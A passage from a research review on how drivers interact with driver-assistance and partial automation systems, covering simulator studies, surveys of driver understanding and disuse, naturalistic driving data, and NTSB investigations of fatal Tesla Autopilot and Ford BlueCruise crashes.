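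Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, also compared a continuous display of the automation's current reliability with a request to take over six seconds before the failure. Drivers took over better with either one than with no display. When failures were predictable, they appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the continuous display than with the request. Like the icing display that showed a confidence level, the continuous display let people prepare before the failure. It would not have helped at AstaZero, where a car that had not detected the obstacle would have shown high reliability until the crash.

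### Unwanted acceleration and braking

Unwanted acceleration is harder to notice than unwanted steering. In Nilsson's simulator, the car gained speed at about 0.1 g, much like a cruise control returning to its set speed after a slower vehicle moves away. Drivers could tell that something was wrong only from the shrinking gap to the vehicle ahead. In an earlier experiment that Nilsson and colleagues review, every driver avoided a crash, but on average they responded when the gap was down to 0.6 seconds.

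None of these experiments tested unwanted braking. Nilsson and colleagues left it out because they considered unwanted acceleration and missing braking more critical. Their simulator's accelerator pedal was also disabled, so drivers could not have used it to cancel the braking. Their judgement is reasonable for the driver's own car, which usually has space in front of it when it slows down for no reason. To gauge the risk of being hit from behind, an experiment would have to measure how long drivers take to press the accelerator and cancel the braking, because that time determines how much speed the car loses. For instance, a car braking at 3 m/s² loses 16 km/h if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond.

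### Drivers who resist emergency steering

Drivers' natural response to automatic emergency steering can spoil a correct intervention. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) put 40 simulator drivers in a situation where a collision was inevitable and the car steered to make it less severe. On the first encounter, most drivers gripped the wheel hard or steered against the system, and about half braked. In a second drive, the researchers told them to hold the wheel loosely, and in a third, the system steered without cause.

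Drivers' grip on the wheel protects them from false steering manoeuvres but also weakens correct ones, and stronger steering by the system does not resolve this conflict. *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios* describes a simulator experiment in which obstacles appeared suddenly in city traffic and the system turned the wheel with different forces. Every version reduced collisions compared with no intervention. Stronger pulls were no more effective, but stronger and longer pulls made the car overshoot more often. Drivers damped the movement between 200 and 600 milliseconds after it began, and part of this range is earlier than the fastest reaction in BMW's study. Drivers with their hands already on the wheel can resist a movement before they have decided whether it is right.

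Designers can disconnect the steering wheel during the manoeuvre, as Alzamili's simulator did when it blocked lane changes. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* argues that this could improve the evasive steering, but that the driver must still be able to compensate when the system acts wrongly. *Automatic Emergency Steering with Distracted Drivers* (2015), by Sieber and colleagues, compared three designs for small evasive movements against no assistance. The results suggest that the feedback to the driver and the choice of actuator, the device that turns the wheels, both influence the outcome. Distracted drivers are important to test because emergency steering is mainly for them, and they are the least able to judge whether it is a mistake.

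### Taking over when the system was coping

A driver can also intervene when the system needs no help. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, studied this using 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute as participants. Their simulated Level 3 car approached a stopped vehicle on a two-lane street and had to pass it in the opposite lane. Each participant experienced 12 versions of this situation. The car could handle all of them, but the experimenters told participants only that it would never request a takeover.

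The participants took over in 57 of the 276 overtakings (21%), and how often they did so depended heavily on the oncoming traffic:

| Oncoming traffic | Car's plan | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None near | Pass without stopping | 8 of 92 |
| A stream of cars close by | Stop and wait | 15 of 92 |
| One car far away | Stop and wait | 34 of 92 |

Close traffic gave participants less reason to intervene than a single distant car did. They worried that the system had not detected the distant car, and some complained that the display did not show oncoming vehicles. Others found their own car's driving too slow or too cautious. Muslim and colleagues conclude that participants took over because the system's driving seemed unsafe to them, not because they wanted to attempt anything the system classified as unsafe. In another 108 cases, participants wanted to intervene but did not.

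These interventions are commissions by the driver in the sense that the situation did not require them. But a participant who suspects that the car has missed an oncoming vehicle, and cannot check, has good reason to brake. In a Level 2 car, braking would be part of the driver's job. Stepping in becomes an error when it creates a new danger, such as when the driver pulls out into a gap that the car had correctly rejected. Here the drivers steered more briskly than the system did, but within normal limits for that speed.

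Designers could reduce needless interventions by displaying the oncoming car, so the driver can tell the system has detected it. They should be careful about raising trust in general, because a driver who never steps in unnecessarily may also wait too long at a real failure. The participants in this study were experts on automation who stayed engaged throughout short drives, so ordinary drivers might intervene much less often after months of uneventful use.

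### What simulators, tracks and roads can measure

Witt and colleagues consider simulators, test tracks and roads suited to different questions. Simulators allow close control, tracks allow violent manoeuvres that would be too dangerous in traffic, and road studies are realistic but need a mature system and elaborate precautions. The setting also affects how quickly drivers react and how surprised they are.

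| Setting | Failures researchers can stage | Effect on reaction time | Effect on surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Any, including ones that end in a crash | The driver feels the car's movements weakly or not at all | A crash has no real consequences, and drivers often meet several failures in one session |
| Test track | Collisions with soft obstacles | Movements are real, but there is little or no other traffic | Drivers know that the researchers control the track |
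| Public road | Mild errors with free space beside the car | Movements and traffic are real, but a safety driver chooses a safe moment | The first error can come as a real surprise, though a safety driver sits alongside |

These simulators did not fully reproduce the feel of a car's movement, which matters most for errors of commission. DeGuzman's simulator did not move, so drivers could notice the unwanted steering only by looking. Nilsson's could move less than 30 centimetres in any direction, so it scaled down the car's acceleration and braking. Drivers may therefore take longer to react to unwanted movements in simulators than in real cars. The difference should be smaller for errors of omission, because the driver of a real car would feel nothing either.

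Studies also differ in when they start and stop timing a driver's reaction. BMW timed drivers from the first sideways movement to the first steering input. Wang and colleagues measured how long before the collision the driver braked or steered past a set threshold. They then paused the simulation, so they did not record whether the manoeuvre would have succeeded. So a designer cannot take a reaction time from one study and subtract it from the time available in another.

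Surprise is the hardest thing to reproduce, because each person can meet a first failure only once. Wang's drivers met seven failures, including one in practice, and DeGuzman's 19 drivers met four. Repeating failures produces more data from fewer people, but after the first one, drivers suspect that another is coming. Testing only first failures requires many more participants. In the Volvo experiments, 76 drivers had a car that did not brake, and 28% of them crashed, an estimate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take roughly 310 drivers, each spending half an hour in the car for a single event.

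## Surveys and field records of how drivers understand and use the messages

Surveys can reach thousands of drivers, far more than these experiments did, and cameras in ordinary cars can record months of driving with no experimenter present. However, surveys capture only what drivers believe or say they do, and recordings don't show why drivers acted as they did.

### What drivers know about their systems

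The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of partial automation with data from 2017 onwards. About half observed real driving, and only one took place in the UK. Drivers were often unsure how much control they still had, and they overestimated what the system could do in bad weather and complex traffic. In two of the studies, drivers rated their own understanding highly but did poorly when researchers tested it. In a study of Chinese drivers, self-ratings and test scores broadly agreed.

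US owners have similar gaps in understanding. For *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) surveyed 1,212 owners of recent cars that had at least three of seven assistance systems as standard. Most owners trusted the systems and found them helpful, but many misunderstood them. AAA's *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2018) reports that nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limits or were wrong about them. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) report in *Understanding the Impact of Technology* that a third of those with automatic emergency braking did not realise that dirt, snow or ice could block its sensors.

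The table gives results from other studies that the two reviews describe. Autopilot is the name of Tesla's partial automation.

| What drivers needed to know | Who answered | Wrong or unaware | Reviewed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot cannot accurately detect pedestrians at night | Over 700 people | 91% | Department for Transport |
| Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel with Autopilot on | Tesla owners and non-owners | About 20% | Department for Transport |
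| What a car's partial and full automation modes do, and who is responsible in each | Drivers in one study | 90% | Department for Transport |
| Adaptive cruise control has certain important limits | 370 owners | 72% | McDonald and colleagues |
| Lane-departure warning works only above a minimum speed | 24 drivers after five simulator trials | 83% | McDonald and colleagues |

People knew the rule about holding the wheel, which Autopilot displays whenever the driver switches it on, much better than the facts that make the rule necessary. They also tended to agree that they had to monitor the system, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale. Most drivers therefore seem to accept that they must supervise the system, but they may not recognise the situations in which supervision matters most.

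The result for lane-departure warning suggests why drivers learn little from experience about when a system works. The warning is silent when the car is safely in its lane, and also when the car is going too slowly for the system to work. The drivers had driven at several speeds, but 20 of the 24 thought the system worked at any speed. A driver who relies on the warning in slow traffic takes silence as a sign of safety when the system isn't checking.

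Owning a system also makes little difference to how well drivers understand it. In a test of knowledge about adaptive cruise control, owners scored 52% and non-owners 47% (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026, *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*). Both groups knew similarly little about its limits.

A wrong belief doesn't always lead to a wrong action, as the quick reactions of BMW's mistaken drivers showed, but beliefs may affect where people use a system. McDonald and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers who didn't know the limits of adaptive cruise control, or were unsure of them, more often used it in risky places such as winding roads. The drivers who took these risks also reported high trust in it.

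### Names and displays

Many drivers first learn about a system from its name. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five partial automation systems (*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). Each driver answered questions about two of the names without being told which brand used them or what the systems did. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the others.

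These figures measure what a name suggests to people unfamiliar with the car, not what owners believe after using it. Drivers also can't always tell from a name whether the car will warn them or act. "Lane assistance" may mean a sound when the car drifts, a brief steering correction or continuous steering. A driver who expects a correction from a car that only sounds a warning may leave the steering to the car, which is an error of omission.

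Some owners don't know that their car has a driver-assistance system. Mason and colleagues describe a US survey of drivers whose cars had forward collision warning with automatic braking, lane-departure warning, adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warning. On average, 81% of people who bought their car new knew that it had a given system, compared with 71% of those who bought it used. New-car buyers were also more likely to give an acceptable description of the blind-spot warning and the adaptive cruise control.

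In a second IIHS study, *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020), 80 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with partial automation and then said what the assistance was doing. Half of them received a short introduction to the display beforehand, and the study also compared a simple layout with a complex one.

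Almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead or adjusted the speed. Most people had trouble when a vehicle ahead was still out of the sensors' range, and neither the introduction nor the layout helped. The introduction did help them recognise when lane centring had paused and better understand why, although many still could not explain the pause.

A cruise control display that shows no vehicle is hard to interpret. It can mean that the road is clear or that the sensors haven't detected a car beyond a hill or bend, so the driver has to compare the display with the road. Participants watched videos and expected questions about them, so they probably studied the display more carefully than they would in traffic.

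Drivers can also miss a message about a change in the system's state. In a French simulator study that the Department for Transport reviews, 38% of the drivers in one group were unaware that the automation could switch itself off when it could not cope. They ignored the light or sound, or took it to mean something else, so the result for them was much the same as a silent failure.

### What sellers, manuals and training achieve

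Mason and colleagues surveyed 3,466 drivers recruited through a crowdsourcing website. Fewer than one in six buyers, of new or used cars, said the seller had told them what adaptive cruise control or lane centring needs in order to work, or when it might not work as expected. New-car buyers were more confident than used-car buyers that they understood the systems, but the two groups did equally well when tested. Almost three-quarters of buyers had tried to learn about their cruise control, mostly by driving with it or reading the manual. Most people who had rented or borrowed a car had not read about these systems in its manual.

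McDonald and colleagues describe a study in which researchers posed as customers at 18 US dealerships. Only six salespeople explained the safety systems thoroughly, and two gave incorrect information that mattered for safety.

The case for teaching all drivers a set body of knowledge draws on aviation. When airlines automated their cockpits, they first added pages to the manuals. The Boeing 727's manual had 342 pages in 1970, and the Boeing 757's had about 1,500 in 1983. Pilots still sometimes let a warning system replace their own checks. In 1988, a crew took off without setting the wing flaps, and the warning system was not working. The crash killed 14 people.

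Airlines then taught pilots how the automation worked, how their own attention would drift and how their job changed when part of it was automated. Equivalent training for drivers would cover what each function does, when it switches on or off and where it fails. It would also teach them that they will watch the road less when the car is driving well, and that they remain in charge.

Airline crashes became rare around the time this training spread, but that doesn't prove the training was the cause. Pilots are also only loosely comparable to drivers. Dunn and colleagues point out that airline pilots receive thousands of hours of training and practice before they qualify, while drivers get minimal instructions before they use the technology in traffic.

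Evidence on whether teaching drivers helps is mixed. Mason and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control reacted sooner when it failed to respond. That supports teaching, though more careful drivers may both learn more and react faster. In driving experiments, a class made no significant difference on Volvo's test track, while crashes at Tsukuba fell to zero after training and repeated practice.

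Driving a partially automated car seems to do little to correct people's first impressions of the system. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) describes an experiment on small differences in marketing and training material. Ninety people who had never used partial automation learned about a real system under an invented name and then drove the car. Many of the differences in their understanding and confidence lasted beyond the drive, and some grew. A short drive in which nothing goes wrong gives people little reason to doubt what they have just learned.

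The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) has since held a workshop to collect opinions on four training formats: a booklet, a video on the car's screen while it is parked, a demonstration by a person in the car, and interactive lessons while driving. The workshop did not measure whether any of these formats changes how people drive. An advantage of formats built into the car is that they can also reach people who rent, borrow or buy the car used.

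### Which systems drivers switch off

A driver can understand a system well and still not use it. Klingegård and Larsson studied this in *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, using an online survey in Sweden in March 2021, when drivers had recent experience of winter. In the survey, 1,822 people reported which of six systems they had and whether they used them. The percentages below come from those counts.

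| System | People who had it | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning or braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 868 | 3% |
| Forward collision warning, with or without automatic braking | 1,214 | 4% |
| Blind-spot detection | 718 | 5% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1,113 | 10% |
| Lane-departure warning | 997 | 24% |
| Lane keeping | 636 | 28% |

Few people drove without the collision systems, while about a quarter drove without each of the lane systems. This is probably because lane systems often respond when the driver leaves the lane on purpose, as they did in the truck study by Grove and colleagues. Blind-spot lights also come on often, but drivers can ignore a light more easily than a sound or a tug on the steering wheel.

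McDonald and colleagues cite interviews with 86 owners of Volvos that had lane-departure warning. The main reason for switching it off was annoying sounds for 40%, not needing it on certain roads for 28%, and false warnings for 24%. Most of these complaints were therefore about unpleasant or unnecessary alerts rather than false ones. This fits Lees and Lee's caution that unnecessary alerts may come to annoy drivers over time.

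Klingegård and Larsson also asked users of adaptive cruise control or lane keeping when they had been forced to turn it off despite wanting to use it.

| Situation | Cruise control (1,002 users) | Lane keeping (461 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty sensors | 45% | 13% |
| Complex traffic | 43% | 27% |
| Bad weather | 31% | 48% |
| Darkness | 7% | 21% |
| Glare | 6% | 45% |
| No such situation | 20% | 18% |

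Most users had thus encountered at least one limit, and the limits differed between the two systems. A driver using both may lose the steering assistance in low sun while the cruise control keeps working, and must then remember that only the cruise control is still on. About 38% of cruise control users and 45% of lane keeping users also chose to turn the system off at least sometimes because it made driving worse.

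The survey includes only limits that drivers noticed. A driver whose cruise control failed to detect a stationary car, but who happened to brake anyway, might not report any limit. The sample is also far from typical. An insurance company recruited participants through Facebook, about 85% of the users were men, and most called themselves early adopters of technology. Swedish drivers in general may well leave more systems off than those surveyed.

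### How drivers answer messages on the road

Dunn and colleagues analysed data from two studies in the Washington area that used cameras and sensors to record every trip. In one, 30 people drove their own cars for about a year. In the other, 120 people each borrowed a car with partial automation for four weeks after a 90-minute briefing and test drive. Most of these borrowers had little or no previous experience of such systems.

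The researchers examined samples of messages from both studies. The sampled messages from the owned cars all come from 12 Teslas, and those from the borrowed cars concern only steering. The table groups the published categories of response, and its rows don't add up to 100% because they leave out less common responses.

| Message | Number | Main action | Only looked at the instrument panel | No visible response |
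|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned cars: forward collision alert | 63 | Braked: 78% | 0% | 13% |
| Owned cars: request to take over steering at once | 61 | Reached for the wheel: 25% | 36% | 23% |
| Owned cars: hands-on request | 391 | Reached for the wheel: 49% | 30% | 16% |
| Borrowed cars: steering request, hands already on the wheel | 331 | Reached for the wheel: 15% | 35% | 38% |
| Borrowed cars: steering request, hands off the wheel | 119 | Reached for the wheel: 70% | 12% | 17% |

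Drivers acted on the collision alert more often than on any of the requests, but that may have little to do with the type of message. The average response came 0.15 seconds after the alert began, compared with 0.51 seconds for takeover requests and 2.23 seconds for hands-on requests. A person can't hear a sound, understand it and brake in 0.15 seconds. Dunn and colleagues tried to leave out responses to the traffic itself, but many drivers had probably already seen the vehicle ahead and were about to brake.

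A crash was seldom imminent when drivers received the warnings that Seaman and colleagues examined, so braking after an alert does not mean that the alert prevented a crash.

A lack of response can also be reasonable. Dunn and colleagues find it surprising that drivers of borrowed cars who had their hands on the wheel ignored 38% of steering requests. But these requests came when the car detected no steering input or was crossing a lane marking. A driver who was holding the wheel lightly may have seen nothing to correct. If so, the system made an error of commission, and the driver was right to ignore the request. The drivers with their hands off the wheel who did not respond to 16% or 17% of requests are harder to excuse. Others looked at the panel and may have taken the wheel later.

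The hands-on requests sometimes reached drivers who needed them. In the owned cars, drivers were drowsy at 3.5% of these requests, compared with 0.6% of ordinary driving with partial automation on, as measured by how long their eyes were closed.

The two studies found opposite patterns in what drivers did between messages. For drivers in their own cars, the odds of doing a task that occupied their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high when partial automation was on as when it was available but off. Drivers in borrowed cars did other tasks less often with the automation on. Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers are cautious while they test a new system and over-rely on it later. Their data fit this idea, but the groups also differed in training, in choice of car and in whether the car was their own. A better test would follow the same drivers from their first week to the end of their first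 year.

The recordings show much less about hazards the car missed. With no alert to sample, researchers find these hazards only if the driver brakes or swerves hard enough to trigger their search software, so they cannot tell an uneventful trip with a missed warning from a safe one.

### Warnings and everyday driving

Warnings may also change how people drive when none is sounding. Agarwal, Yang and Konana examined this with sensor data from 195,743 cars that one manufacturer sold in 2018 and 2019. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* gives the differences from cars without assistance systems, after adjustment for vehicle features and driver demographics:

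| Equipment | Hard braking | Speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot detection | 6.8% less | 9.3% less |
| Lane-departure and forward collision warnings | 5.7% more | 5.3% more |

With each additional month with the systems, blind-spot detection reduced speeding by another 0.40% and lane-departure warning increased it by 0.32%, widening the gap between them.

Agarwal argues that drivers react automatically to urgent warnings and learn little from them, and that they may take more risks because they feel protected. He argues that a blind-spot light gives drivers time to think, so they learn from it. This explanation remains a guess, because the sensors recorded speed and acceleration but not what drivers were thinking. He suggests repeating the warning after a lane departure to encourage reflection. But this might lead more drivers to switch the system off, since annoying sounds are already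 the main reason they give for doing so.

Hard braking is an ambiguous measure of danger, because a driver who brakes hard after a correct collision warning is responding as the designers intended. The increase in speeding is more worrying, since no warning is meant to make a driver speed up. But people who drive fast on long motorway trips may be keener to buy cars with forward collision warning, and the adjustments may not account for that. Such choices don't explain the steady change over time as easily, which suggests that at least part of the effect is real.

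### Effects on crashes

Aukema and colleagues still give the clearest comparison of a warning alone (16% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead) with a warning plus automatic braking (49% fewer). Only 4% of the Swedish owners did not use the warning. If the same share of US owners had switched it off, the reduction for the other 96% of cars would be about 17%, so switched-off warnings would explain little of the gap.

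Drivers braked after 78% of the recorded alerts, but the warning prevents few crashes because most alerts go to drivers who are watching the road and would have braked anyway. Drivers who crash are more often those who are distracted or asleep, or who respond too late, and automatic braking doesn't need their response.

Klingegård and Larsson cite two further estimates. Collision warning with brake support, combined with adaptive cruise control, reduced rear-end crashes in which the equipped car struck another by 38%. This estimate does not separate the effect of emergency braking from that of the longer following distance that cruise control may keep. Cars with lane keeping were 9% less likely to run off the road, but the system had no significant effect on head-on crashes or on sideswipes between cars travelling in the same direction.

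Disuse matters more for lane keeping. If 28% of owners had it switched off, as in the Swedish survey, a 9% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a reduction of about 12.5% for those who used it. This estimate is rough because drivers who leave the system on may already be more careful. A quieter or more accurate design could prevent more crashes simply because more people would leave it on.

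All these results fall far short of what lane systems and collision warnings could do in principle. McDonald and colleagues cite an estimate that forward collision warning could prevent 2.3 million US crashes a year. The estimate was based on matching the features of past crashes to what the system can do, so it is best read as an upper limit. Crash rates also leave out needless braking that ends without a collision, which appears instead in drivers' complaints.

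Mason and colleagues note that researchers know less about how partial automation, which steers or controls speed continuously, affects crash risk than about the effects of warnings and emergency braking. Dunn and colleagues studied cars that drivers owned and found that crashes and near-crashes were about as frequent per minute with the assistance on as with it available but off. Their model accounted for differences between drivers, but not for road or traffic. If drivers used the assistance mainly on easier roads, where they would have had fewer near-crashes anyway, the similar rates could hide some added risk.

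## Crash and defect investigations

Crash rates across thousands of cars cannot show how a single crash happened, but investigators can sometimes reconstruct one almost second by second from data stored in the car. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, determines the probable causes of the crashes it investigates and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. NHTSA, the regulator, separately investigates whether vehicles have safety defects.

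### A crossing truck and a barrier

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of an oncoming Tesla Model S that was running on Autopilot. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was travelling at 119 km/h, 14 km/h over the limit, when it hit the side of the trailer. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate, which was an error of omission and a silent failure. The driver also made an error of omission by not reacting to the truck.

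CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’* reports the NTSB's findings that Autopilot had not malfunctioned and that it gave no warning because it was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised the design for letting the driver disengage for long periods. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, but the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

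NHTSA opened a defect investigation of 43,781 Teslas in June 2016 and closed it the following January. The closing document, *Investigation* (Habib, 2017), lists no crashes or deaths in its table of failures, although the text below the table describes the death at Williston. Presumably NHTSA did not count the crash as a failure because the system had worked as designed, which means a system omission can contribute to a death without being a defect.

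Almost three years later, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under another trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died too. CFJC Today's *NTSB* (2019) reports that neither the driver nor Autopilot stopped for the trailer in either crash. The second truck was crossing the road at about 18 km/h, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Publicity about the first crash evidently did not prevent a similar one.

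The 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, began when the car steered towards a barrier, an error of commission. The driver was playing a game on his phone, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Attentive drivers in BMW's road study quickly noticed and corrected unwanted steering, but a driver absorbed in a game can miss an error of commission as easily as an error of omission.

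### San Antonio, February 2024

The NTSB's 2026 report concerns two crashes involving the Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. A camera on the steering column monitors the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car gives an eyes-on request with a chime, which is delayed by three seconds if the driver is looking at the instrument panel. If the driver still doesn't look up, the messages become more urgent, and the car eventually brakes to 10 km/h or stops. Looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer.

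A 44-year-old man in San Antonio, Texas, was following directions to a charging station at night. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of the highway, probably with some of its lights on.

| Time before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | Gave an eyes-on request with a chime | Had looked away for at least 5 s |
| 12 s | No recorded response to the Honda | Could have seen the Honda from here on |
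| 8 s | Gave another eyes-on request with a chime | Had again looked away for at least 5 s |
| 5 s to 0 s | Rated the driver as attentive and gave no message | Looked at the navigation screen for 4 s and at the road for 1 s in total |
| Impact | Hit the Honda at 120 km/h without braking | Did not brake or steer |

The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

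The second request came early enough for the driver to stop. The car was about 267 metres from the Honda, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 70 metres, plus the distance it covered while he reacted. But the request was only to look at the road, because the system had apparently not recognised the Honda as a hazard. Three seconds later he was looking at the navigation screen to follow its directions. Nothing suggests that the directions were wrong.

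In the last five seconds, the driver looked up three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look reset the timer but was too short for him to tell that the Honda was stationary. Regulation 171 leaves it to manufacturers to deal with drivers who, like him, alternate between a screen and brief looks ahead. The NTSB concluded that Ford's design did not effectively counter this kind of distraction.

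The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has stricter criteria for its top safety ratings. The car must warn drivers who look away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Under the three-second rule, the second request would have come at least two seconds earlier. The ten-second rule might have produced a warning in time, but that depends on where the driver looked between the two requests, which the NTSB could not establish.

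The NTSB calculated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly too high, because his first long glance must have begun at least 34 seconds before the impact. The error does not affect the agency's conclusion that he was distracted and relied too much on the automation. Shortly before the crash, another driver had avoided the same Honda with a quick lane change.

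### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, shortly after three in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise in another Mach-E as she drove through roadworks in Philadelphia. She was travelling at about 115 km/h in a 72 km/h zone. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around them just before the Mach-E arrived.

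| Time before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 26 s | Gave an eyes-on request with a chime | Had looked away for at least 5 s, and was looking at the road again 3 s later |
| 5 s to 0 s | Recorded her gaze as being on the windscreen and rated her as attentive | Faced forward |
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Detected a moving vehicle 71 m ahead and to the right, probably the one that had swerved | Held what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel |
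| 1.6 to 0.6 s | Detected no vehicle ahead in its lane | No response |
| 0.4 s | Detected a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, with the lowest confidence rating | No response |
| Last 0.2 s | Triggered a collision alert, which may not have reached her | No response |
| Impact | Hit the Hyundai at 117 km/h without braking | Did not brake or steer |

The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars, one standing beside the Hyundai and the other getting out of it. The NTSB estimated from a later blood test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver to be impaired. Newsday reported at the end of March 2026 that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence and that the case was still pending.

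To find out why the car had rated the driver as attentive, investigators put another person in the same position in an identical model. When this person looked at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the camera system always classed the gaze as on the windscreen. The camera sat below the phone and could not see what was between the driver's eyes and the road. The monitoring system made an error of omission by not prompting a distracted driver to pay attention.

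The NTSB thinks she probably held the phone there to avoid further requests. If so, the earlier request changed where she held the phone but did not bring her attention back to the road. Her motive is a guess, however, because she did not give the NTSB an interview and investigators had no access to the phone.

Speeding also gave her less time to see the stopped cars. The road layout allowed a clear view of them for about five seconds at her speed, compared with almost eight at the legal limit, though the swerving car may have blocked part of that view.

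Ford fitted the car with a cruise control that can follow the speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without this feature. They can also set the feature to allow up to 32 km/h over the limit. The NTSB concluded that the feature was off, because the car was going more than 32 km/h over the roadworks limit. This conclusion assumes that the camera had read the roadworks signs. The car's map still gave the old limit of 89 km/h, and an allowance on top of that would have permitted the car's speed.

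### Why neither Ford braked

Three functions in each car might have responded to a stopped vehicle: adaptive cruise control, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 105 km/h, it would not slow for stationary vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford did not want cars to brake for no reason in fast traffic. Ford thus accepted errors of omission to avoid errors of commission, at the speeds where hitting a stopped vehicle does the most harm. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this restriction.

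The emergency braking had no such speed limit for vehicles, but it acted only at the highest of six confidence ratings. In Philadelphia, the recorded rating stayed at the lowest level. The alert required less certainty, which fits the principle that a wrong alert does less harm than wrong braking, but it still came too late to be useful.

A lower threshold for braking would hardly have helped once the system had detected the Hyundai. Only 0.4 seconds remained, and full braking in that time could have cut the car's speed by about 12 km/h. Full braking two seconds before impact would have been just about enough to stop the car. Judging by the recorded data, earlier detection would have helped more than braking on weaker evidence.

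Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and a camera to recognise a stationary car reliably enough to brake at such speeds at night. The Mach-E had done well in safety tests, but those tests did not cover such conditions. Euro NCAP ran the fastest test of braking for a stopped vehicle, at 80 km/h, and the US braking tests were at 40 km/h.

The new US emergency-braking standard covers stationary vehicles at the speeds of both crashes, including in the dark. Above 100 km/h, however, it only requires the brakes to activate and does not specify how much they must slow the car. In an NTSB example, a car that began braking from 119 km/h as early as one that just manages to stop from 100 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 63 km/h. One analysis of US crashes estimates the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact at about 76% at 119 km/h and under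 1% at 63 km/h.

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB named driver distraction and overreliance among the causes of both crashes, along with the driver's impairment in Philadelphia. It recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short glances and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also recommended that BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on, and with tighter limits on speeding. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA has been separately investigating BlueCruise since 2025.

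### Speeding up towards the hazard

In Yokohama, Japan, in April 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following another car when that car changed lanes to avoid the scene of an earlier crash. The Tesla accelerated into the scene, killing one motorcyclist and injuring two. *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) describes the case. The system made an error of omission by not responding to the obstacle and an error of commission by speeding up towards it.

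Cruise control normally speeds up when a slower vehicle leaves the lane, which is right if the road ahead is empty but can be disastrous if that vehicle was hiding an obstacle. The drivers at AstaZero similarly saw an obstacle suddenly come into view, but their car kept its speed.

A Japanese court convicted the Tesla's driver of negligent driving causing death and injury. It did not rule on whether the obstacle detection was defective, because it was unclear whether the system had malfunctioned or reached a limit of its design. The dead motorcyclist's family sued Tesla in California, arguing, among other things, that the system was defective because it judged a driver's engagement only from the hands. The court there dismissed the case because it considered Japan the better place to hear it.

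A committee of Japanese engineers, lawyers and human-factors researchers invented a crash to explore who would be responsible, and held a mock trial at Meiji University in December 2022. In the scenario, a slightly sleepy driver has used partial automation for about two hours. His car is following a lorry at 80 km/h with its cruise control set to 120 km/h. The lorry changes lanes, and an object lies on the road ahead. The driver expects the car to slow down, but it accelerates. He brakes and steers abruptly, loses control and overturns the car.

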